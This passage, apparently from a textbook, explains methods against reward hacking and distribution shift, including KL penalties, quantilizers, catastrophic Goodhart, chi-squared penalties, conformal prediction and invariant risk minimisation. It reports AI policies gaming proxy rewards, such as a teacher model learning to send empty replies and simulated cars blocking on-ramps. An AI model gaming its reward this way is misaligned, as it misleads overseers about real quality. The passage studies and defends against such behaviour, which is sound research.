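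One proposal is to train chatbots with assistance games. One language model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, and would gain little by fooling the simulated person, because the judge would be given the task. But the judge's verdict would itself be a proxy reward, so the assistant could learn to hack it.

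## Keeping the system close to trusted behaviour

An assistant that learned to fool such a judge would probably have to write things that ordinary assistants hardly ever write. Developers can discourage this without knowing what is wrong with the judge, by limiting how far training moves a policy from one they already trust. They usually use the KL penalty from chatbot training, which subtracts $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ from the average proxy reward, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_0$, the model's starting policy, is the trusted one. Developers assume that the error in the proxy reward $r$ is small for the kinds of response that $\pi_0$ usually gives, and the objective includes no estimate of that error.

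The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the trusted policy $\pi_0$ towards high rewards. If one response scores a point more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$. A response that $\pi_0$ could never give stays impossible whatever its score. But language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty discourages strange responses but rules out very few.

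### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer, which ranks the actions of a trusted policy by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. With this weighting and $q = 0.1$, the system picks from the best tenth of what a person might do, as measured by the proxy.

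Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under trusted behaviour and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything below the top fraction and scales up the rest to add up to one, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $c(a) \geq 0$ is the harm that the proxy overlooks, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

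The designers need only believe that trusted behaviour rarely causes the harm, even if they don't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

The next table shows what a smaller $q$ buys if the proxy scores of trusted actions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| $q$ | Average gain in proxy score | Largest possible growth in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
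| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar guarantee, since drawing $n$ responses makes any one of them at most $n$ times as likely to appear.

A cap on how much each action's probability can increase is much stricter than a limit on the KL divergence, which is an average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.37$ has a divergence of at most 1 nat, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 2.7 in a million. Another policy within the same 1-nat limit could raise it to about 9.5%.

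The bound depends on the harm never being negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it fails when some actions can be much better than the proxy indicates. Suppose a person chooses equally among ten actions, of which nine have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9, so that the person does no hidden harm on average. If the tenth action has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ always takes it and does 9 units of harm. Following Taylor, Carey also shows that when there are no such hidden benefits, quantilizing gives the best guarantee of any strategy.

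According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the system quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.1$, a harmful plan that takes ten unusual steps can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately bad proxies. In one, the agent was meant to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations, depending on the task. They beat reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$ in the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game,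 the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. They may have done worse there because networks trained on a few hundred games only approximate the right distribution.

### Errors with heavy tails

A small KL divergence limits how often a policy does rare things, but it doesn't limit how much reward the policy collects when it does them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this matters. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

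$$\lim_{u \to \infty} e^{tu}\Pr(U > u) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding $u$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $u$ increases. An example is a power law such as $u^{-3}$. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

If the proxy rewards of $\pi_0$'s responses are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any average proxy reward you like at any divergence above zero, however small. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and scale up the responses that score above it until their total probability is $c/t$. Since each scores at least $t$, the average rises by at least about $c$. The cost is roughly

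$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

With $c = 10$, every row of this table describes a policy that gains at least 10 points of proxy reward:

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence, power-law tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the divergence needed falls towards zero as the target scores become rarer and more extreme, while with the exponential tail it stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from $\pi_0$ has almost the same average true reward as $\pi_0$. Under the power law, a policy can therefore gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no increase in true reward, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

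Quantilizers have a related problem. When the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, responses that score above a very high threshold are on average no better than ordinary responses from $\pi_0$. (The proof uses a slightly stronger definition of a heavy tail.) A quantilizer picks these high-scoring responses, so as $q$ shrinks, its gain in true reward disappears and its bound on harm gets looser.

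Training works much better when true quality $V$ and error $X$ are both light-tailed and independent. The factor $e^{U/\lambda}$ then splits into $e^{V/\lambda}$ and $e^{X/\lambda}$, so training tilts the policy towards true quality as well as towards error. If both are normal, with variance 1 for quality and 4 for error, then $\lambda = 0.1$ raises average quality by 10 and average error by 40, so the average score rises by five times as much as quality does.

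Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, though. In an example from the paper, quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and scores are noisy only for mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of average. Almost every very high score belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error, so average quality levels off as the required score rises. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

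To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or parts of words), and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A policy could gain far more from the same divergence by simply picking good responses.

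This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. It is weaker evidence about larger models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Developers can rule out such policies by capping the reward, but a cap can also misspecify the goal. For example, a capped reward can penalise a trading system equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

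Earlier experiments on ordinary reward hacking found that true reward falls with too much optimisation, even with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the errors in those experiments were light-tailed, the fall was probably due to dependence between error and quality, against which a KL penalty offers no general protection.

### When the trusted policy is itself a guess

All of this assumes that the developers have the trusted policy. Usually they have only a record of what people they trust did. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that nobody knows how to write down a suitable distribution explicitly, so the natural substitute is a model trained to imitate people.

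Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show how keeping a policy close to an imitation of a trusted person can fail even when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. In a situation unlike any in the record of the person's behaviour, the imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose it gives 1% to one of them. A policy that always takes this action has a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$ nats from the imitation, but its divergence from the real person is infinite, because the person's probability of taking the action is zero.

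Repeating the action may add no penalty beyond that for taking it once. Suppose the 1% probability comes from a hypothesis that the person always acts this way in the new situation, and that under every other hypothesis the person never does. After the policy takes the action once, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis all the probability. The imitator then assigns the action probability 1, so each repetition adds a penalty of $\ln 1 = 0$.

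The main theorem in the paper generalises this. It assumes that the imitator gives prior weight to every computable way of predicting the person, and that this weight halves for each extra bit of program length. It also assumes that something unprecedented happens. Then some policy gets as close as you like to the highest utility possible under the imitator's model, and its total divergence from the imitator from then on is limited by the length of a short program. The program has to describe the utility function, the new event and a number that sets the policy's target utility, and it also includes a fixed amount of code for a search.

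The proof takes any program that predicts the person and adds an instruction to maximise utility once the new event has occurred. Until then, both versions make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay at their prior value, as with "get the coin" and "go right" in CoinRun. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the extended programs keep at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight, and the penalty for following them is at most about $\Delta \ln 2$ nats. For 1,000 bits, that is 693 nats, however long the agent then acts.

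The bound doesn't depend on how well the trusted people behaved, and it depends only indirectly on the amount of data. More data help only because the events that have never happened become more complicated to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit.

The policy is dangerous if near-perfect scores on the written utility function come from bad behaviour, which is a separate assumption. No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the team tested the idea on a language model. Mixtral, an open model, played a student in a conversation, and a trained version of Mixtral played the teacher. After each reply from the student, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how positive the reply sounded. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed budget of KL divergence from the original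 Mixtral for each 256-token episode, instead of a penalty.

An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, which fitted many more replies into the episode. The first few empty replies used much of the budget, but after them the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher only partly succeeded at this. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time.

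Since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, a policy within 10 nats of real teachers could always behave this way only if at least about one real conversation in 22,000 went like that. Cohen and colleagues think that implausible, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from their imitation. When episodes were made longer with the same total budget, silence was as common or more common. The divergence per token fell, so developers looking at that measure would have missed this.

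The experiment is small, with three usable runs per budget, and the harm was only a rude teacher. It also doesn't confirm that the best-scoring policies are simple in general. But it does show reinforcement learning finding a cheap way to switch an imitator into a different mode, which is the central step of the proof. (The paper's remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which asks for help where a Bayesian one would guess.)

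An imitator can also make the opposite mistake and be too certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that learn from an expert's recorded movements, and found that ordinary neural networks became extremely certain in situations the expert had never visited. Suppose the robot's movement has a standard deviation of 0.1 and differs from the imitator's prediction by 0.5. If the imitator's own standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If it is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats, and the penalty forces the robot to copy a guess. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the data, made learning faster and more stable.

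This matches what happened with dead pixels, where the Bayesian average kept too many possibilities open and the single best-fit network kept too few. Using an imitator as the trusted policy therefore doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty under distribution shift, because how much the penalty constrains the system in a new situation depends on how uncertain the imitator is there.

### Penalising unusual states

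In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. They define reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. But a policy optimised for average speed had the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps never arrived.

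Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu_0$ be the same for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

If the correlation is $\rho$, and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ are the improvements over the base policy in standard deviations, then

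$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. With a divergence of 4, the bound is $-0.25$, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues train policies to maximise the proxy minus a penalty of this form.

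Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of probabilities where KL divergence uses its logarithm. Always taking an action that had a probability of one in a million gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. In the power-law example above, moving from the first row to the second cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 10 million, so using chi-squared divergence stops the penalty for that way of cheating from shrinking.

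The other change is to compare states as well as actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy's actions stayed close to the base policy's, with only slightly less insulin given at each step. But the small differences added up, and the patient's glucose ended far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because it has no later states.

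The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
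| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Any penalty was far better than none. The new penalty had a large advantage on the glucose and tomato tasks and a slight one on the chatbot task, where a larger reward model served as the true reward. The comparison overstates how well every penalty method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which designers can't observe.

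Their theorem instead uses the correlation to set the strength. Designers could estimate the correlation by having people rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but rare errors can make the estimate wrong. An error of 1,000 points on one action in a million adds 1 to the variance of the error, which may greatly weaken the correlation. A sample of 10,000 rated actions would miss such an error 99% of the time.

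### Tests from 2026

Recent results for the KL penalty are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a model with 8 billion parameters against a judge with 14 billion, then evaluating it with a stronger judge. The model hacked the reward about as much with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 as it did with no penalty. By contrast, the dialogue policies of Eisenstein and colleagues got much worse when the penalty was weaker. Perhaps text close to ordinary writing was enough to exploit the judge in the newer test, so the model didn't have to diverge much from the reference model.

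In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was a model's confidence in its own output, which training can raise without improving the output. A small KL penalty moderately reduced the resulting collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with a penalty on solutions whose reward changes sharply when the policy's weights change slightly. The KL penalty worked "decently well" on models with up to 3 billion parameters, but the new penalty did better, especially with weak reward models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), a theoretical paper, points out that a reward's sensitivity to the weights is separate from its correctness, and that earlier proofs connecting the two need extra assumptions. It also notes that a KL penalty limits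 how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change.

### The cost of staying close

Useful new behaviour also departs from $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ would write a correct proof of some hard theorem once in a billion attempts, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 20.7 nats. A policy that always uses an equally rare trick to fool the reward model has the same divergence. A developer who sets the divergence limit low enough to exclude the trick also excludes the proof, unless the proof's reward is higher.

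In the pandemic simulation, the chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking but achieved only about a ninth as much improvement as training on the true reward. Cohen and colleagues concede that any such penalty may limit what a superhuman system can do, and aim for decent performance without catastrophe. That is probably a good trade-off where the trusted behaviour is already nearly good enough, as in customer service, but it is a poor one where people want a system because nobody can yet do the task.

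Trust also depends on the situation. The quantilizer's bound limits its harm only relative to what trusted behaviour would cause in the same conditions. A driver from San Francisco may cause hardly any accidents at home but many in a Boston winter, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ based on that driver's behaviour could cause up to ten times as many in Boston as the driver would.

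## Methods that assume something stays the same

A driver's experience in San Francisco is useful in Boston only if something about driving is the same in both cities. Every correction for distribution shift depends on a constant of this kind. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, point out that without any assumption the correct labels in the new setting could be arbitrary, and no amount of unlabelled data would narrow them down. The main methods differ in what they hold fixed:

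| What stays the same | What may change | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between inputs and labels | How common each kind of input is | Reweighting, weighted conformal prediction |
| The causes of the label | Whatever merely accompanies them | Invariant risk minimisation |
| The independence of several clues, given the label | Almost everything else | Partially specified models |
| Nothing, but the true outcomes keep arriving | Anything | Online conformal prediction |

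### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift only the mix of inputs changes. With $p$ for training and $q$ for use, the average error $\ell$ in use is then a weighted average over the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x,y)] = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Importance weighting gives each example a weight equal to the share of its type in deployment divided by the share in training. Suppose 90% of a car's training images show daytime and 10% show night, but the car will drive equally often in both. Each day image gets the weight $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each night image $0.5/0.1 = 5$. If the model errs on 2% of day images and 12% of night images, weighting changes the measured error from 3% to the correct 7%.

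The price is a noisier estimate, because a few night images count for half the total. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

For 1,000 images, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. It would be about 40 if only 1% of the images were taken at night, and about 4 if only one was.

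If there are no night images, the weight for night would be $0.5/0$, and there is no image to apply it to. The day images then carry only half of the total weight. Software that rescales the weights to make up the difference would report an error of 2%, which is correct for daytime but does not measure the error at night.

Engineers usually have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If it assigns an input probability $c$ of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. In one experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues, a flexible classifier assigned $c = 1$ in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so they limited $c$ to between 0.01 and 0.99. The limit was harmless in that experiment, but when an input really has no counterpart in training, an infinite weight is a useful warning, and the limit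 replaces it with an ordinary-looking number.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a model's past errors to set a range of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car in front. Engineers run the finished model on 99 fresh cases, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error. For a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest error, $Q$, and report each new estimate $\hat f(x)$ as the range $\hat f(x) \pm Q$.

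The proof assumes only that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though the intervals will be wide. It also holds under hypothesis misspecification, which made the coin-tossing reasoner nearly certain of a falsehood.

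The 90% coverage is an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case, so it isn't guaranteed for each kind of input. For example, if the training mix had nine day images for every night image, intervals that contained the truth for 96% of day images and 36% of night images would meet the 90% target. Their coverage would fall to 66% if day and night images became equally common.

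The weighted form of Tibshirani and colleagues corrects this average. When a new input $x$ arrives, calibration error $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the new input's own share, $w(x)$ over the same total, goes to an imaginary error of infinite size. The interval extends to the error below which 90% of the weight lies. With 90 day and 10 night images for calibration, a new night image has a share of $5/105$, or about 5%, and the interval is finite. With 99 day images and one night image, its share would be a third. More than 10% of the weight would then be at infinity, so the interval would have to be infinite too. That is useless for driving, but it doesn't mislead anyone about how much the data show.

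Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary intervals contained the truth 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The shift satisfied all the method's assumptions by design. The relation between inputs and labels stayed the same, the ratio $w$ was known or easy to estimate, and the test data contained no kinds of input that were missing from the training data.

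The theorem also assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance. The boats in the oil-spill study violated this assumption because their earlier measurements determined where they went next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighted method to such shifts, including those that build up over several rounds.

### Adjusting as errors arrive

If the true answer becomes known after every prediction, a method can do without assumptions about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate $\alpha_t$ after each step:

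$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to cancel one miss.

If misses push $\alpha_t$ below zero, the next interval covers every possible value, so it can't miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. The rate therefore never strays far outside the range from 0 to 1, and adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

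$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 steps, the share of misses must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%, whatever the data. After 1,000 steps, it could still be as high as 28%.

This average is over time, within the one sequence that occurred, and it doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular step. A forecaster who repeatedly gave nine infinitely wide intervals and then an empty one would also average 90% coverage. So the evidence that the intervals are useful has to come from experiments. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and showed four where intervals with a fixed error rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed near 90% over two-year windows for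 all 12.

Later work has shortened recovery time after a shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is unknown. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tests a method on simulated data with an abrupt change. The method's intervals contained the truth 90.5% of the time with an average width of 2.9, while four alternatives needed widths of 3.9 to 6.3.

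| Method | Guarantee for a 90% target | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least 90% | Draws of the calibration set and the new case |
| Weighted | At least 90% | The same draws, with the new case from the shifted mix |
| Online | Tends to 90% in the long run | The steps of one sequence |

### Causes that persist across environments

Reweighting can't help a model handle snow if the training data contain none. The model might still cope if it relied on features that mean the same thing in any weather. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can learn to classify the background, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows from one country and 90% of those from another stand on grass, the link between grass and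 cows varies by country, but cows have the same shape in both.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a numerical example with three quantities, which can be thought of as exposure to a germ ($X_1$), the severity of the illness ($Y$) and the dose of medicine ($X_2$). Exposure causes illness, which determines the dose. The random variation in exposure and illness has variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables has coefficients of 0.09 for $X_1$ and 0.91 for $X_2$ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Predicting from $X_1$ alone is less accurate, but its coefficient is 1 in both environments and would still be 1 if doctors changed how they prescribed.

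Invariant risk minimisation looks for such a predictor. It learns a set of features $\Phi$ and a rule $v$ for predicting from them, and requires the rule to be the best possible one in every training environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi, v} \sum_e R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \arg\min_{\bar v} R^e(\bar v \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. This is too hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

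$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{s \mid s=1}\, R^e(s \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

in which $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction. The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number $s$ slightly above or below 1 wouldn't reduce the error in any environment. A rule based on the dose alone would need a coefficient of 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, so any single value incurs a penalty.

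Invariant risk minimization can fail even with unlimited data. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features keep their relation to the label and $d$ others don't. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor if there are more than $d$ training environments. With $d$ or fewer, some predictor that uses only the unreliable features has a lower error than the right one. Photographs could easily have hundreds of unreliable features, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

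In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost perfectly near the training environments and uses the unreliable features everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty, because the penalty is computed only where there are data. If the relationship between the unreliable features and the label reverses in a distant environment, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero.

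The simplified version of invariant risk minimization used in practice introduces further failures. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that it can miss the natural invariance in very simple problems and do worse than ordinary training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that this happens because the simplified penalty allows some predictors that the original constraint would rule out, and training favors them whenever they fit the training data better.

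In CoinRun, the method would have needed environments with the coin in different places, because if the coin is always at the right-hand wall, "go right" is as stable across environments as "get the coin".

### What the benchmarks show

By 2020 such methods were hard to compare fairly because studies used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven image datasets that are each divided into several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks, each on all but one of a dataset's domains, and tested each network on the domain left out.

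Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 67.2% for the best of the nine methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credited the strong baseline to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, and did not conclude that improvement is impossible. *ERM++* (2023) later reported that, with still better tuning, ordinary training also outperformed the newer methods.

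In DomainBed's tests on handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both scored about 52% when the researchers chose the settings using the training domains. When they chose the settings using data from the hidden domain, ordinary training scored 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2%. The invariance method therefore had an advantage only when the researchers could use data that showed what the shift looked like.

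Recent results are a little more favourable. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, still found that existing methods often fail to beat ordinary training consistently, and blamed theories that assume many diverse domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes newer methods that do better. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) returns to the coloured digits, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a new causal method. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains:

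| Test | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches (June 2026) | 83.8% | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| Coloured digits, 500 examples (June 2026) | 69.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% |
| Coloured digits, 2,000 examples (June 2026) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| Photographs only, whole network trained (October 2026) | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.0% |

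The new causal method in the last row beat ordinary training by two to four points on three datasets when the researchers trained only the final part of the network. The advantage disappeared when they trained the whole network, but they tested this only with photographs as the hidden domain, where the pretrained network already had little room to improve.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers a plausible explanation for the mixed record. The methods work when the misleading feature is simple and changes a lot between environments, as colour does, but the shifts in DomainBed are mostly subtle and complicated. Using unlabelled data from the new setting doesn't reliably help either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that, in tests with misleading features, most existing adaptation methods generalised poorly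 and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of them are designed to make the inputs from both settings look alike, and can end up matching the backgrounds.

Large models still had trouble with misleading correlations in mid-2025, when *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reported that the best vision-language model scored 37.9% on a benchmark of them.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that a single pooled predictor is suboptimal when the same input calls for different labels in different domains. A predictor that also receives information about the domain can do better, just as a driver can do better when told which country's traffic rules apply.

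### Estimating error from partial structure

Steinhardt and Liang assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of each other once the label is known. This is a partially specified model, because it describes only one aspect of how the data arise. They do not assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, or that any full model of the data is correct.

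A simple case shows why this is enough to estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose three classifiers each use one view to answer a yes-or-no question, and classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whatever the answer is. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, so with $b_i = 2a_i - 1$,

$$2\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) - 1 = b_i b_j$$

If the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then $b_1b_2 = 0.48$, $b_1b_3 = 0.32$ and $b_2b_3 = 0.24$. Therefore $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, and the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

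Steinhardt and Liang extend this idea to many classes and to losses that depend on a model's probabilities, provided the loss is a sum with one term for each view. They tested it on digits made by combining every third pixel from each of three images of the same number, and darkened the test images towards the edges. Their estimates closely followed the true error even under heavy darkening. Retraining on the unlabelled dark images hurt slightly when the shift was small but helped a great deal when it was large. Building the digits this way ensured that they met the independence assumption, which real data seldom meet.

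If the views share errors, the method fails without warning. For example, when three classifiers are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every case, and the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. The method therefore can't correct for errors shared across an ensemble of reward models. Afrin and Shihab proved that shared errors can't be detected from scores alone, and assuming that the views are independent means assuming that there are none.

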